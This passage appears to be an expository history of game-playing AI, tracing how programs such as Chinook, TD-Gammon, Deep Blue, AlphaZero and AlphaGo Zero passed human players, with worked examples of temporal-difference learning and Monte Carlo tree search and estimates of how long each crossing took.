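Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta had started Chinook in 1989, aiming to beat the human world champion. Draughts suits search, a method that needs little learning. A position offers about eight moves, and alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip any line of play that one of the players would avoid. Samuel had calculated that, with ideal pruning, a program could look ten moves ahead by scoring some 66,000 positions instead of about a billion. On faster computers, search could find much of what Samuel's formula missed. Chinook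 had to search only eleven moves ahead to find the forced loss that followed Nealey's losing move.

The abstract of *Reviving the Game of Checkers* (1991) attributes Chinook's strength mostly to brute force and calls knowledge its Achilles' heel. The team made up for this with endgame databases, which list every position with up to a certain number of pieces as won, lost or drawn. When a line of search reaches one of these positions, the program can look up the result instead of estimating it. By 1994, according to the University of Alberta's *Project Milestones*, the databases held all 444 billion positions with eight pieces or fewer. People adjusted the weights used to judge the remaining positions by hand over five years.

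Chinook's main opponent was Marion Tinsley. *CHINOOK The World Man-Machine Checkers Champion* (Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues, 1996) describes him as being as close to perfection as a human can be. In 1990 Chinook came second to him in the US National Open, which entitled it to challenge for the world title. The American and English federations refused to sanction a match between a person and a machine for a human title. In an exhibition match that December, Tinsley won one game against Chinook and drew thirteen. Nobody had come closer to beating him in a match for over 40 years.

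Tinsley narrowly beat Chinook in their first man-machine championship in 1992. In the 1994 rematch, he withdrew with pancreatic cancer after six draws, and Chinook took the title. Chinook's team attributed this win to "human frailty". Stronger evidence of Chinook's ability came two years later, when it finished far ahead of the strongest players at the US Championship. The University of Alberta dates Chinook's clear superiority over every human to 1996, the year the team retired it.

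The databases also made it possible to solve the game. Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to examine one by one. But proving that Black can draw requires finding only one adequate move for Black in each position that can arise when Black plays those moves, whatever White plays. The databases give the result once few enough pieces remain, and by 2005 they covered positions with up to ten pieces. On 29 April 2007 the team announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Most tournament games begin with three moves chosen at random. Chang, a journalist who covered the announcement, reported that the team had solved 21 of the 156 such openings, but Alexander Moiseyev, the world champion in that form of the game, told him that people were already no longer worthy competitors.

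*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) puts the field time at about 38 years, from 1956 to 1994, or a little over 33 if the count starts around 1961. AI Impacts warns that its data come mostly from Wikipedia, and its argument for 1956 is weak because it relies on a rise in IBM's share price after a demonstration to shareholders. Samuel's own rating of his rote learner is better evidence, and it puts machines above the average novice by 1959 at the latest. The 1994 date is based on a title won by withdrawal, which does not prove reliable superiority. Counting from 1959 to 1996 instead gives 37 years, so the two corrections barely change the estimate. For about a quarter of a century within that period, hardly anyone was working on the problem.

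### Learning from the next prediction

Temporal-difference learning is a form of reinforcement learning in which a program adjusts each prediction towards the one it makes a moment later. Samuel's delta was an early version, and *KnightCap*, a paper about a chess program, credits him with introducing the technique. Richard Sutton later turned it into a general algorithm, TD(λ).

Suppose a backgammon program estimates its chance of winning from two things, the number of points it holds (places on the board where it has at least two pieces) and the number of single pieces it has left exposed:

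chance = 0.5 + w₁ × (points held) + w₂ × (exposed pieces)

Initially, w₁ is 0.05 and w₂ is −0.05. With two points and one exposed piece, the estimate is 0.55. In the next position the program has three points and no exposed piece, so the estimate rises to 0.65. The earlier estimate now looks 0.10 too low. The program multiplies this error by a learning rate of 0.1 and by the amount of each feature in the earlier position. It adds the results, 0.02 and 0.01, to w₁ and w₂, which become 0.07 and −0.04. With the new weights, the earlier position scores 0.60, halfway between the two original estimates.

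The exposed piece also received some of the credit, although it may have contributed nothing. A single update cannot separate the effects of the two features, but they occur in different combinations over thousands of games, so such mistakes tend to cancel out.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the general rule for a weight *w*, where Y(t) is the estimate at step *t*, α is the learning rate and ∇Y(k) is how strongly the estimate at step *k* depends on that weight:

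w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) × ∇Y(k), summed from k = 1 to t

The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back a correction reaches. The example above used λ = 0, which corrects only the latest estimate. With λ = 0.5, the estimate before that would get half the correction and the one before it a quarter. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. After enough games, the results influence even the estimates for opening positions. Samuel's program used the result of a game only to decide whether Beta copied Alpha's formula and whether Alpha got a black mark.

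### TD-Gammon, version by version

Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, learned by imitating recorded expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. He then trained a neural network by temporal differences alone. Its only input was the number of pieces at each position, and it began with random weights and chose the moves for both sides. The play in the first games was very poor, and a game could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 between people. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit its opponent's exposed pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games it played about as well as Neurogammon, at a strong intermediate level.

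For version 1.0 of TD-Gammon, Tesauro added the hand-made features he had built for Neurogammon, such as the strength of a blockade. Version 2.0 had much more training and searched ahead to the opponent's possible replies. By 1993, according to *The Neural Network That Mastered Backgammon* (1992), version 2.1 had played 1.5 million games against itself. Tesauro tested all three versions against leading players. A win counts one point, or two if the loser has removed no pieces from the board, and players can double the stakes during a game.

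| Version | Moves searched | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Its own | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Its own and the reply | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon, including Kit Woolsey and Joe Sylvester | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 (by 1993) | Its own and the reply | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

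Dice make short matches unreliable, so the trend is less certain than it looks. If the result of a single game typically differs from the average by two points, the total over 40 games typically differs from its average by about 13. Judging by the scores alone, version 1.0 could have been as good as its opponents, and version 2.1 could have been clearly worse than Robertie. Hans Berliner's program BKG won a short match against the world champion in 1979, but Robertie, a former world champion, later estimated that it would lose 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against players of that level.

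Expert analysis of the moves is therefore better evidence than the match scores. On the same scale, Robertie put the best earlier commercial program at −0.66 and TD-Gammon 1.0 at between −0.2 and −0.25. He judged version 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point of the world's best players, and the likely favourite in a long session because it never got tired. Woolsey checked dozens of its games with "rollouts", in which a computer plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls. He concluded that its positional judgement was far better than his own, though he still claimed an edge in some technical positions.

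TD-Gammon also changed how people played. For 30 years, experts had played certain opening rolls by moving a single piece to a point where the opponent could easily hit it. TD-Gammon's rollouts favoured splitting the two rearmost pieces instead. Using the program's own rollouts to support its choice is somewhat circular, but the new move did well in tournaments and almost entirely replaced the old one.

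All this makes TD-Gammon roughly equal to the best players, but it is hard to establish when programs clearly passed them. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, says in passing that Backgammon Snowie and GNU Backgammon, which built on Tesauro's method, became superhuman between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, but he cites no evidence. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, still called backgammon programs comparable to the world champion, while he placed draughts programs above the best humans. If programs passed the best players around 2000, the method time would be about ten years, most of it spent closing the last small gap.

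### Dice, smoothness and computing power

Tesauro thought the dice partly explained his success. They force a program that plays itself into positions it would not have chosen, and they ensure that even random play eventually ends. Without them, a self-taught program may keep to a narrow set of positions in which a terrible strategy happens to work. Tesauro noted that researchers had encountered this problem with Samuel's draughts program and in Go.

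Later experiments suggest that a learner needs variety and can get it from somewhere other than dice. The chess program in *KnightCap* used temporal-difference learning and went from a rating of 1650 to 2150 in three days and 308 games. By the Elo formula, it should then have scored about 95% against its former self. Its makers gave much of the credit to playing people online instead of playing itself. Schaeffer, Hlynka and Jussila (2001), in *Temporal Difference Learning Applied to a High-Performance Game-Playing Program*, returned to draughts and found that learned weights could compete with the ones people had spent five years tuning for Chinook. So the lack of dice does not make draughts unlearnable, though this learner had the benefit of a program that was already very strong. (Programs have since taught themselves chess and Go without dice.)

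The argument from smoothness is stronger. In backgammon, a small change in the position usually makes a small change in the chance of winning. TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which should have ruined its play. It still ranked the candidate moves correctly because they led to similar positions with similar errors. In draughts, one quiet move can turn a draw into a certain loss, as it did for Nealey, and a general impression of the position doesn't reveal the danger. TD-Gammon's weaknesses fit this explanation. Woolsey thought people could still beat it in technical positions where they could calculate the right play.

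Smoothness also helps explain why search mattered less. There are 21 possible dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by several hundred. Because neither people nor programs could look very far ahead, judgement decided most games.

Greater computing power clearly helped TD-Gammon, which ran on an IBM workstation (an RS/6000, according to Tech Monitor). At Samuel's 30 seconds a move, 1.5 million games of 50 moves would have taken more than 70 years. But more time alone would not have brought Samuel's program to master level, because his old formula had stopped improving after 50,000 book moves. A faster computer would have helped him mainly by allowing deeper search, as it did for Chinook, or a richer formula, such as a neural network, which can make the value of one feature depend on the others. Tesauro's first network even developed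 internal patterns that resembled the features an expert might have written down, which Samuel had never got a program to do. But Tesauro's programs played above the intermediate level only after he had added features by hand.

The best human players were also closer to perfect play in draughts than in backgammon. Backgammon experts had been playing some common opening rolls wrongly for a generation, so a program with sound judgement could gain on them quickly. In draughts, Tinsley made almost no mistakes, and perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so a program had to be close to perfect to finish above him.

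## Chess

Most of the researchers who left draughts for chess in the 1960s built programs that, like Chinook, relied on deep search and hand-coded knowledge. Such programs took about half a century to pass the best human players. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules of chess and overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest such programs, in four hours.

### Half a century of ratings

Alex Bernstein's program was the first to play complete games of chess. It ran around 1957, on the same model of IBM computer as Samuel's draughts program. AI Impacts thinks it was probably the machine Moravec placed at 800 points. If so, chess programs spent almost no time below the human range, because the first one that could play a complete game already played like a beginner.

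Programs covered the 2,082 points from 800 to Carlsen's 2882 in 49 years, an average of about 42 points a year. The figures below for Mac Hack, Belle and Deep Thought are the ones usually quoted, and come from games against humans in American tournaments, where ratings run a little higher than international ones. Deep Blue's figure is inferred only from its match with Kasparov, who was then rated just under 2800. Deep Blue scored 3½ points out of 6, which corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points.

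| Year | Machine | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Probably Bernstein's program | about 800 | Moravec's diagram |
| 1967 | Mac Hack VI (MIT) | about 1400 to 1500 | American tournaments |
| 1983 | Belle (Bell Labs) | about 2250 | American tournaments |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | Swedish list |
| 1988 | Deep Thought (Carnegie Mellon) | about 2550 | American tournaments |
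| 1997 | Deep Blue (IBM) | about 2850 | Six games against Kasparov |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | Swedish list |
| 2020 | Leader in July | 3558 | Swedish list |

A single line through all these data points would be misleading, because research machines and commercial ones developed separately. The commercial Super Constellation, which had a 4 MHz processor according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, was about 600 rating points weaker than Belle, a research machine with special circuits for chess.

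The research machines gained 55 to 60 rating points a year until Deep Thought, then only about 33 a year until Deep Blue. Progress may really have slowed between grandmaster and world champion level. But the lower rate is calculated from Deep Thought's rating in American tournaments and Deep Blue's rating over six games, and an error of 100 points in either would change it substantially.

The commercial programs gained 58 points a year from 1984 to 2006 and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. The 22-year average could hide a slow stretch just before 2006. But if programs had found it harder to improve near the top of the human range, their progress should have sped up once they passed it, and instead it slowed slightly. There is therefore little sign that the rate of progress changed near the level of the best human players.

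Faster computers account for part of the gain. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes matches between old and new versions of Stockfish with different amounts of thinking time. It attributes 30–50% of the preceding decade's progress to hardware and the rest to better software. The matches were fast, and the split may differ in slow games.

### Deep Blue and the end of the crossing

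Deep Blue used 480 purpose-built chess processors and searched about 200 million positions a second. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015) estimates that Kasparov could not have examined more than three to five a second. Yet Kasparov and Deep Blue were about equally strong. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, so Kasparov would have tied the match if he had drawn one of the games he lost. He had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. IBM then retired Deep Blue after the rematch, so nobody could find out how it would have done over more games.

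Later matches suggest that the best humans could still compete with machines for several years. Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in 2003. But in 2005 the machine Hydra won five games and drew one against Michael Adams, one of the world's ten strongest players. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, by then the undisputed world champion, 4–2. These results fit the date of 2005 or 2006 from the rating lists.

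The comparison slightly understates Deep Blue's strength, because the programs that drew in 2002 and 2003 ran on much less powerful hardware. Deep Blue may have been better than Kasparov in 1997.

The date also depends on how long the players have to think. Early programs did best in fast games, which gave people little time to plan. In slow games, and especially in correspondence chess, a person could follow a few important lines further than a program that examined every line.

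### Learners that stopped short

While search programs were rising in the ratings, a few researchers tried to make programs learn chess by temporal differences, the method Tesauro's program had used to learn backgammon. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reviews these attempts. NeuroChess, from 1995, used a neural network with 175 input features that its designer had chosen, and won 13% of its games against GnuChess, a conventional program.

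A few years later, KnightCap gained 500 rating points in three days, which looks much more impressive. One of its makers' improvements was to apply each correction to the position at the end of the line of play the program expected, rather than to the position on the board. The position on the board may be in the middle of an exchange of pieces, when its score means little.

KnightCap's starting weights also helped a great deal. Its makers gave it sensible values for the pieces (one for a pawn, four for a knight or bishop, six for a rook and twelve for a queen) and set every other weight to zero. With these values alone, it avoided short-term tactical errors and had a rating of 1650. When they instead set every weight to the value of a pawn, it started at about 1250 and needed more than 1,000 games to reach 1550. It gained about 0.3 points a game, compared with 1.6 in the famous run.

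KnightCap learned poorly from self-play. After 600 games against itself, it scored only 11% against the version that had learned by playing online, which makes it about 360 rating points weaker. Chess has no dice to vary the play, so KnightCap's games against itself were too much alike.

All these ratings come from fast games on the internet. KnightCap levelled off at about 2150. With a learned set of openings and thousands more features, it later reached 2400 to 2500, but on a server where ratings were 200 to 250 points higher. Programs that searched faster and deeper still beat it easily. *KnightCap* suggests that a program could improve far more if it learned which lines to search.

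Lai's program Giraffe, which he wrote as a master's student at Imperial College London, did learn this. One of its neural networks scored positions and another estimated how likely each move was to be the best. The second network ranked the best move in its top three, out of about 35 legal moves, in 70% of positions. Giraffe followed a line for as long as its estimated probability stayed above a threshold, so it searched likely lines further than unlikely ones.

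To get enough variety, Lai took 5 million positions from games between computers and made one random move in each. Giraffe then played itself for twelve moves at a time from these positions and adjusted how it scored positions. To save time, Lai spent a few seconds before this self-play teaching it the rough values of the pieces. It then scored about 6,000 out of 15,000 on a test of strategic understanding. Training raised the score to about 9,500 in 72 hours on a machine with 20 processor cores, after which it stopped improving. The finished program played at about the level of an International Master, which put it in the top 2.2% of rated tournament players but hundreds of rating points below the world champion.

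Giraffe rose quickly through much of the range of human play but stalled within it, so it has no training time from below to above human performance. Even so, in 2015 it was the best evidence of how far a program could get by teaching itself chess.

### How AlphaZero learns

Lai is also one of the authors of the AlphaZero papers. AlphaZero's method came from DeepMind's work on Go, and it uses a single neural network for both of the jobs that Giraffe divided between two. The network receives the board position and produces a probability *p* for each move and a value *v*, which estimates the result from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. At first its internal settings are random, so both outputs are useless. Training repeats the following steps:

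1. From the position on the board, the program runs 800 simulations, each of which follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that is new to the search. It favours moves with a high probability, moves that have led to good positions, and moves it has seldom tried.
2. The network estimates the value of the new position. The program includes this estimate in the average for every move on the line that led there.
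3. After the simulations, the program chooses a move at random in proportion to how often it tried each one. It does the same for the other side until the game ends.
4. The rules determine the result *z*: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. Training changes the network a little, so that *v* moves towards *z* and the probabilities move towards *π*, the proportions in which the search tried the moves. New games use the changed network straight away.

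The first two steps are a form of Monte Carlo tree search. In the last step, training reduces this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The final term discourages extreme settings inside the network. To illustrate the other two, suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and gives the position a value of 0.1. The search tries the moves 560, 160 and 80 times, so its proportions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the player to move goes on to win. The first term is 0.9², or 0.81, and the second is about 0.89. Raising the value to 1 would reduce the first term to zero. The second can fall only to about 0.80, when the network's probabilities equal the search's proportions. Each update moves the network only a small part of the way toward these targets, because similar positions will lead to losses in other games.

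Searching ahead gives a better move than the network's first guess. When the network learns to reproduce that move, the next search starts from better guesses and can improve on them again. Samuel had to fix the value of the pieces to keep his program's formula tied to winning. AlphaZero doesn't need fixed piece values, because *v* is trained to predict the actual result of the game.

The program also supplies the randomness that dice would provide. It chooses each move with probability proportional to the number of times it tried that move in its search, so the games differ, and it adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search.

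The method combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network. Earlier chess programs that used Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than those that used alpha-beta search, and alpha-beta programs with neural networks could not compete with those that used faster, handwritten evaluation. Silver and colleagues suggest that the combination works because Monte Carlo tree search averages many of the network's estimates, so their errors tend to cancel out. Alpha-beta search follows the best line it can find, so one badly overrated position can determine the move.

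### Four hours and 19 million games

AlphaZero trained for about nine hours and played 44 million games of chess against itself. It passed Stockfish after four hours, three sevenths of the way through its training steps, when it had played roughly 19 million games. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000.

Stockfish was already far stronger than any human, so AlphaZero must have passed the best human before the four hours were up. How long before is uncertain, because DeepMind measured its progress in games against other programs, at one second per move, and did not test partly trained versions against people. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) that independent training runs gave similar results, so the four-hour result was not due to luck.

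| Learner | Training | Start | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnightCap, with piece values | 308 games online, 3 days | 1650 | 2150 |
| KnightCap, all weights equal | More than 1,000 games online | about 1250 | about 1550 |
| Giraffe | 72 hours on 20 cores | 6,000 of 15,000 on a strategy test | 9,500 on the test; about International Master |
| AlphaZero | 9 hours on more than 5,000 chips, 44 million games | Random moves | Just under 3500 |

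AI Impacts read AlphaZero's final rating from a small graph with unclear labels, so the figure is approximate. KnightCap learned far more from each game than AlphaZero did, but it had a head start and then stopped improving.

DeepMind also trained a separate copy on shogi, a Japanese relative of chess with a larger board, in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. The settings were the same as for chess, except for the exploration noise and the schedule for the size of the updates. After two hours this copy passed Elmo, the computer shogi champion. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong. Adding shogi took people very little extra work, whereas Deep Blue and Chinook could not have been adapted to a second game so easily.

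### The match with Stockfish

In the match DeepMind announced in December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

Chess programmers, including Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the match conditions. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had designed it to decide when a position needed more time. Stockfish had one gigabyte of memory to store positions it had already examined, which is little for a program running 64 threads. The version used was a year old and had no opening book. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's special chips, which Stockfish could not use, so nobody could say whether the hardware was equal. VentureBeat also noted that the claims had not yet been peer reviewed.

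Silver and colleagues addressed most of this with new matches, published in *Science* in 2018. They gave each program three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and ran Stockfish on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess championship it had won in 2016. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won by a large margin against a January 2018 development version of Stockfish and against a variant with a strong opening book.

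The new score of 57.5% corresponds to a lead of only about 52 Elo points. The first conditions may therefore have exaggerated AlphaZero's advantage, though stronger play and longer games also produce more draws, which bring any score closer to 50%. The two programs' hardware can't be compared exactly because they need different kinds of processor. But AlphaZero still outscored Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, when it examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did.

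The dispute hardly affects the comparison with human players, because AlphaZero was hundreds of points above Carlsen whether it was 100 points above Stockfish, 50 above or slightly below.

### What the four hours presuppose

The 49 years start in 1957, when nobody knew how to write a strong chess program and the computers of the day could not have run one. DeepMind started the four hours in 2017 with a learning method that already worked for Go and the hardware to run it.

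AlphaZero used hardly any of the chess knowledge that programmers had accumulated over those decades. It had the rules, a network whose shape matched the board and a limit on the length of games. The older engines served mainly as opponents to measure it against. Most of the research it needed came from work on neural networks for recognising images and on tree search for Go. That research took many years, and the first attempts to apply parts of it to chess failed.

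The method time for neural networks that learn chess from play is about 22 years, counting from NeuroChess in 1995. A stricter count, starting from the first use of AlphaZero's particular combination of techniques in chess, gives less than a year. But an observer in 2000 or 2015 would have seen neural networks that had learned chess and were still worse than the champion, and would not have known which change was missing.

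The hardware was as important as the method. AlphaZero used 5,000 first-generation tensor processing units, chips that Google designed for neural networks, to play the games, and at most several dozen newer ones to train on them. Four hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more than two years on one. Each chip could do up to 92 trillion simple operations a second, or about 6.6 × 10²¹ for all of them over the four hours. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 would have needed about 200 years to do that many. Chips rarely reach their maximum speed, but even if these ran at a tenth of it, the same work would have taken that supercomputer two decades, so a researcher who had thought of AlphaZero during the Deep Blue match could not have run it.

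Chess therefore resembles the hardware overhang that Hall described. The rules also give every game an exact score. A computer can play a simulated game in seconds, so AlphaZero could practise as fast as its chips allowed.

### Engines and champions today

Conventional programming soon caught up with AlphaZero. In January 2020 the developers of Stockfish 11 put it 150 points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero. Later that year they replaced much of its handwritten evaluation with a small neural network, an idea that came from shogi programs. They found that the new version, Stockfish 12, won at least ten times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost. They removed the last of the handwritten evaluation in Stockfish 16.1. The program still uses alpha-beta search, so it combines an older search method with learned evaluation.

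Stockfish 19 came out on 5 September 2026, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). In its developers' tests, it gained up to 44 points on Stockfish 18, which had gained up to 46 on Stockfish 17. Engines are therefore still improving two decades after they passed the best human players.

The best human player has not kept pace with chess engines. Carlsen led the world list of 1 May 2026 with 2840 points (*Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700*, 2026), 42 below his record. Stockfish 17.1, from 2025, has about 3680 points on one list for standard chess. If the two ratings are comparable, that 840-point lead means Carlsen should score less than one point in a hundred games against Stockfish.

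Each engine list also has its own scale. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one variant of chess with shuffled starting positions and 3829 in another. Subtracting a human rating from either would give a number that looks precise but may be off by hundreds of points.

Stockfish 11's developers estimated that, on an ordinary four-core processor, it would be level with the human champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. If the champion had two hours for the first forty moves, Stockfish would have about seven seconds for all forty.

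## Go

AlphaZero's method came from work on Go. Search and hand-coded knowledge, the combination behind Deep Blue and Chinook, never took Go programs beyond amateur level. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

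A Go player chooses from about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). Judging a position was a harder problem than the number of moves. A chess program can begin by counting pieces, but the stones in Go are all alike, and whether a group survives may depend on a fight that has not started yet. Alpha-beta search needs a formula to score the positions it reaches, and nobody managed to write a good one for Go.

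### From Handtalk to Monte Carlo tree search

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, and programs passed human beginners within 19 years. By Grace's count, they then took at least 30 years to pass the experts.

Handicaps give a rough measure of how strong programs were at the time. The weaker player puts extra stones on the board before the game starts, about one for each amateur rank of difference. In 1997 Handtalk, a program by the retired chemist Chen Zhixing, won a prize by beating amateurs aged 11 to 13, but it needed an 11-stone handicap. The next year Martin Müller, a Go programmer and strong amateur, gave another leading program 29 stones and still won.

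Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, needs no formula to judge a position. It uses playouts, which are like the rollouts that backgammon experts used to check TD-Gammon's moves, but with quick, partly random play. Playouts alone had produced only weak amateur play in Go. Coulom's program also stored the results in a tree of moves and replies, and spent more playouts on the moves that were winning.

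Programs then improved quickly. In 2008 MoGo beat a professional with a nine-stone head start, and in 2012 Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a former champion, with a four-stone head start. By 2015 Zen and Coulom's Crazy Stone had reached the rank of 6 dan on KGS, an online Go server. They were stronger than nearly all amateurs but still far weaker than the leading professionals.

### What AlphaGo took from people

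DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks to guide it. It learned partly by imitation and partly from self-play:

1. A "policy network" learned to predict human moves from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 KGS games, played by people of 6 to 9 dan. After three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), it predicted the move correctly 57% of the time. The best earlier system managed 44.4%.
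2. A much faster but cruder predictor, also trained on human games, supplied the moves for playouts. It was right only 24.2% of the time but took two millionths of a second per move, 1,500 times less than the policy network.
3. A copy of the policy network played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself in one day, and reinforcement learning made its winning moves more likely. It then beat the original in more than 80% of games.
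4. A "value network" learned to estimate who would win a position. It trained for a week on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

When DeepMind trained the value network on human games, the network memorised the results of particular games, and its error was about twice as high on new positions as on familiar ones. Self-play supplied enough separate games to nearly close that gap.

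AlphaGo's search weighs the same things as AlphaZero's: a move's average result *Q*, its probability *P* and the number of times *N* the search has already tried it. The search follows the move with the highest total of *Q* and a bonus based on the other two:

total = Q + c × P / (1 + N)

If *c* is 1, a move with an average of 0.55, a probability of 0.4 and nine tries scores 0.59. Another move with an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.3 and two tries scores 0.60, so the search looks at that move next. The full program also adjusts the bonus for the total number of tries. For each new position it reaches, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one playout.

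Imitation alone left AlphaGo weaker than the players it imitated. Without search, the policy network was about 370 rating points below Zen, although it learned from players ranked at least as high as Zen. A network that predicts most of an expert's moves can still lose a game through one bad move. However, the network trained only by imitation guided the search better than the stronger version trained further by self-play. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

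### Three matches

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2 dan professional, 5–0. No program had previously beaten a professional without a handicap. The two also played five informal games with less thinking time, and Fan won two of them.

Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, was a much stronger opponent. In March 2016 an improved AlphaGo beat him 4–1. Lee won the fourth game after playing a move that the policy network had given a very low probability, and AlphaGo played badly for some time afterwards.

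A third version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 out of 60 online games against top professionals around the start of 2017. It beat Ke Jie 3–0 in May, and Google announced AlphaGo's retirement that month, as Digital Trends reported. The online games, though fast, are better evidence of Master's strength than the Ke Jie match. If its chance of winning each game had been below 95%, its chance of winning all 60 would have been below 5%. A 95% chance corresponds to a lead of about 500 rating points over the average opponent. This supports Grace's date of 2017 without relying on her argument from the results of two AlphaGo versions.

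### What AlphaGo Zero left out

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a version that used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how it started from random moves and trained only by self-play. It also used no playouts or hand-made descriptions of the board, both of which earlier versions used, and a single network replaced the separate policy and value networks.

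Like AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and a network whose shape matched the board. Its designers also built in the knowledge that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's value. They tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run, so the published training time leaves out some of the work.

AlphaGo Zero's training loop was nearly the same as AlphaZero's in chess, with 1,600 simulations per move instead of 800. The main difference was that a new network started generating the training games only if it beat the current one in more than 55% of 400 games.

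| Time from the start of training | What AlphaGo Zero could do |
|---|---|
| 0 hours | Random moves |
| 3 hours | Chased captures, much like a human beginner |
| 19 hours | Grasped the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups safe |
| Within 24 hours | Beat a network of the same design trained on human games |
| 36 hours | Passed the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| 72 hours | Beat that version 100–0 at match speed, after 4.9 million games of self-play |
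| 40 days (second run, larger network) | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, after 29 million games of self-play |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professional moves, but it lost to AlphaGo Zero, which had found a different way to play. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, capturing sequences that can run diagonally across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

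The 36-hour mark is a reasonable estimate of when AlphaGo Zero passed the best human. The AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol had a rating of 3,739 on DeepMind's scale, and World Economic Forum (2017) gives Ke Jie's rating as about 3,700. DeepMind tied its scale to Fan Hui's rating but extended it mostly through games between programs, so the two numbers may not be strictly comparable. If the comparison is off by a few hundred points, the true time could be several hours earlier or later. AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength at Go within 24 hours, according to Silver and colleagues.

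Press coverage understated the computation used in training. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reported that AlphaGo Zero had only four processing units and played 4.9 million training games in three days. Those four tensor processing units were in the single machine that played the matches. The self-play games took about 0.4 seconds a move. If they averaged 200 moves, one machine would have needed more than 12 years to play them all, so DeepMind must have had something like 1,500 machines working in parallel. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, cites OpenAI's estimate that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, an image-recognition network that had been among the largest experiments six years earlier.

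### Decades and hours

The method time for Go depends on which part of the final method we count from. In 1994, Nicol Schraudolph and two colleagues trained a neural network to play Go by temporal-difference learning, but such networks played only weakly on small boards. Monte Carlo tree search was introduced in 2006, and in 2008 Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair published work on neural networks that imitated expert moves.

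| Measure | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field time | Programs better than beginners (by 1987) | AlphaGo above every human (2017) | At least 30 years |
| Method time, neural networks that learn from play | 1994 | 2017 | 23 years |
| Method time, Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 | 2017 | 11 years |
| Method time, networks that imitate experts | 2008 | 2017 | 9 years |
| Training time, AlphaGo Zero | Random moves | Passes the version that beat Lee Sedol | 36 hours |

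The count from 1994 is closest to the count for chess, where neural networks that learned from play took about 22 years. The count from 2008 fits AlphaGo Zero least well because that version used no human examples. Earlier versions of AlphaGo did depend on imitating them.

AlphaGo Zero played like a beginner after three hours and left the human range about 33 hours later. DeepMind describes its progress as smooth, without the setbacks that earlier research had suggested. The claim that systems cross the human range quickly holds very well for this one system. Go programs as a whole spent more than 20 of the 30 years below strong amateur level, then rose from that level to best in the world in about two years.

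### Was AlphaGo a jump?

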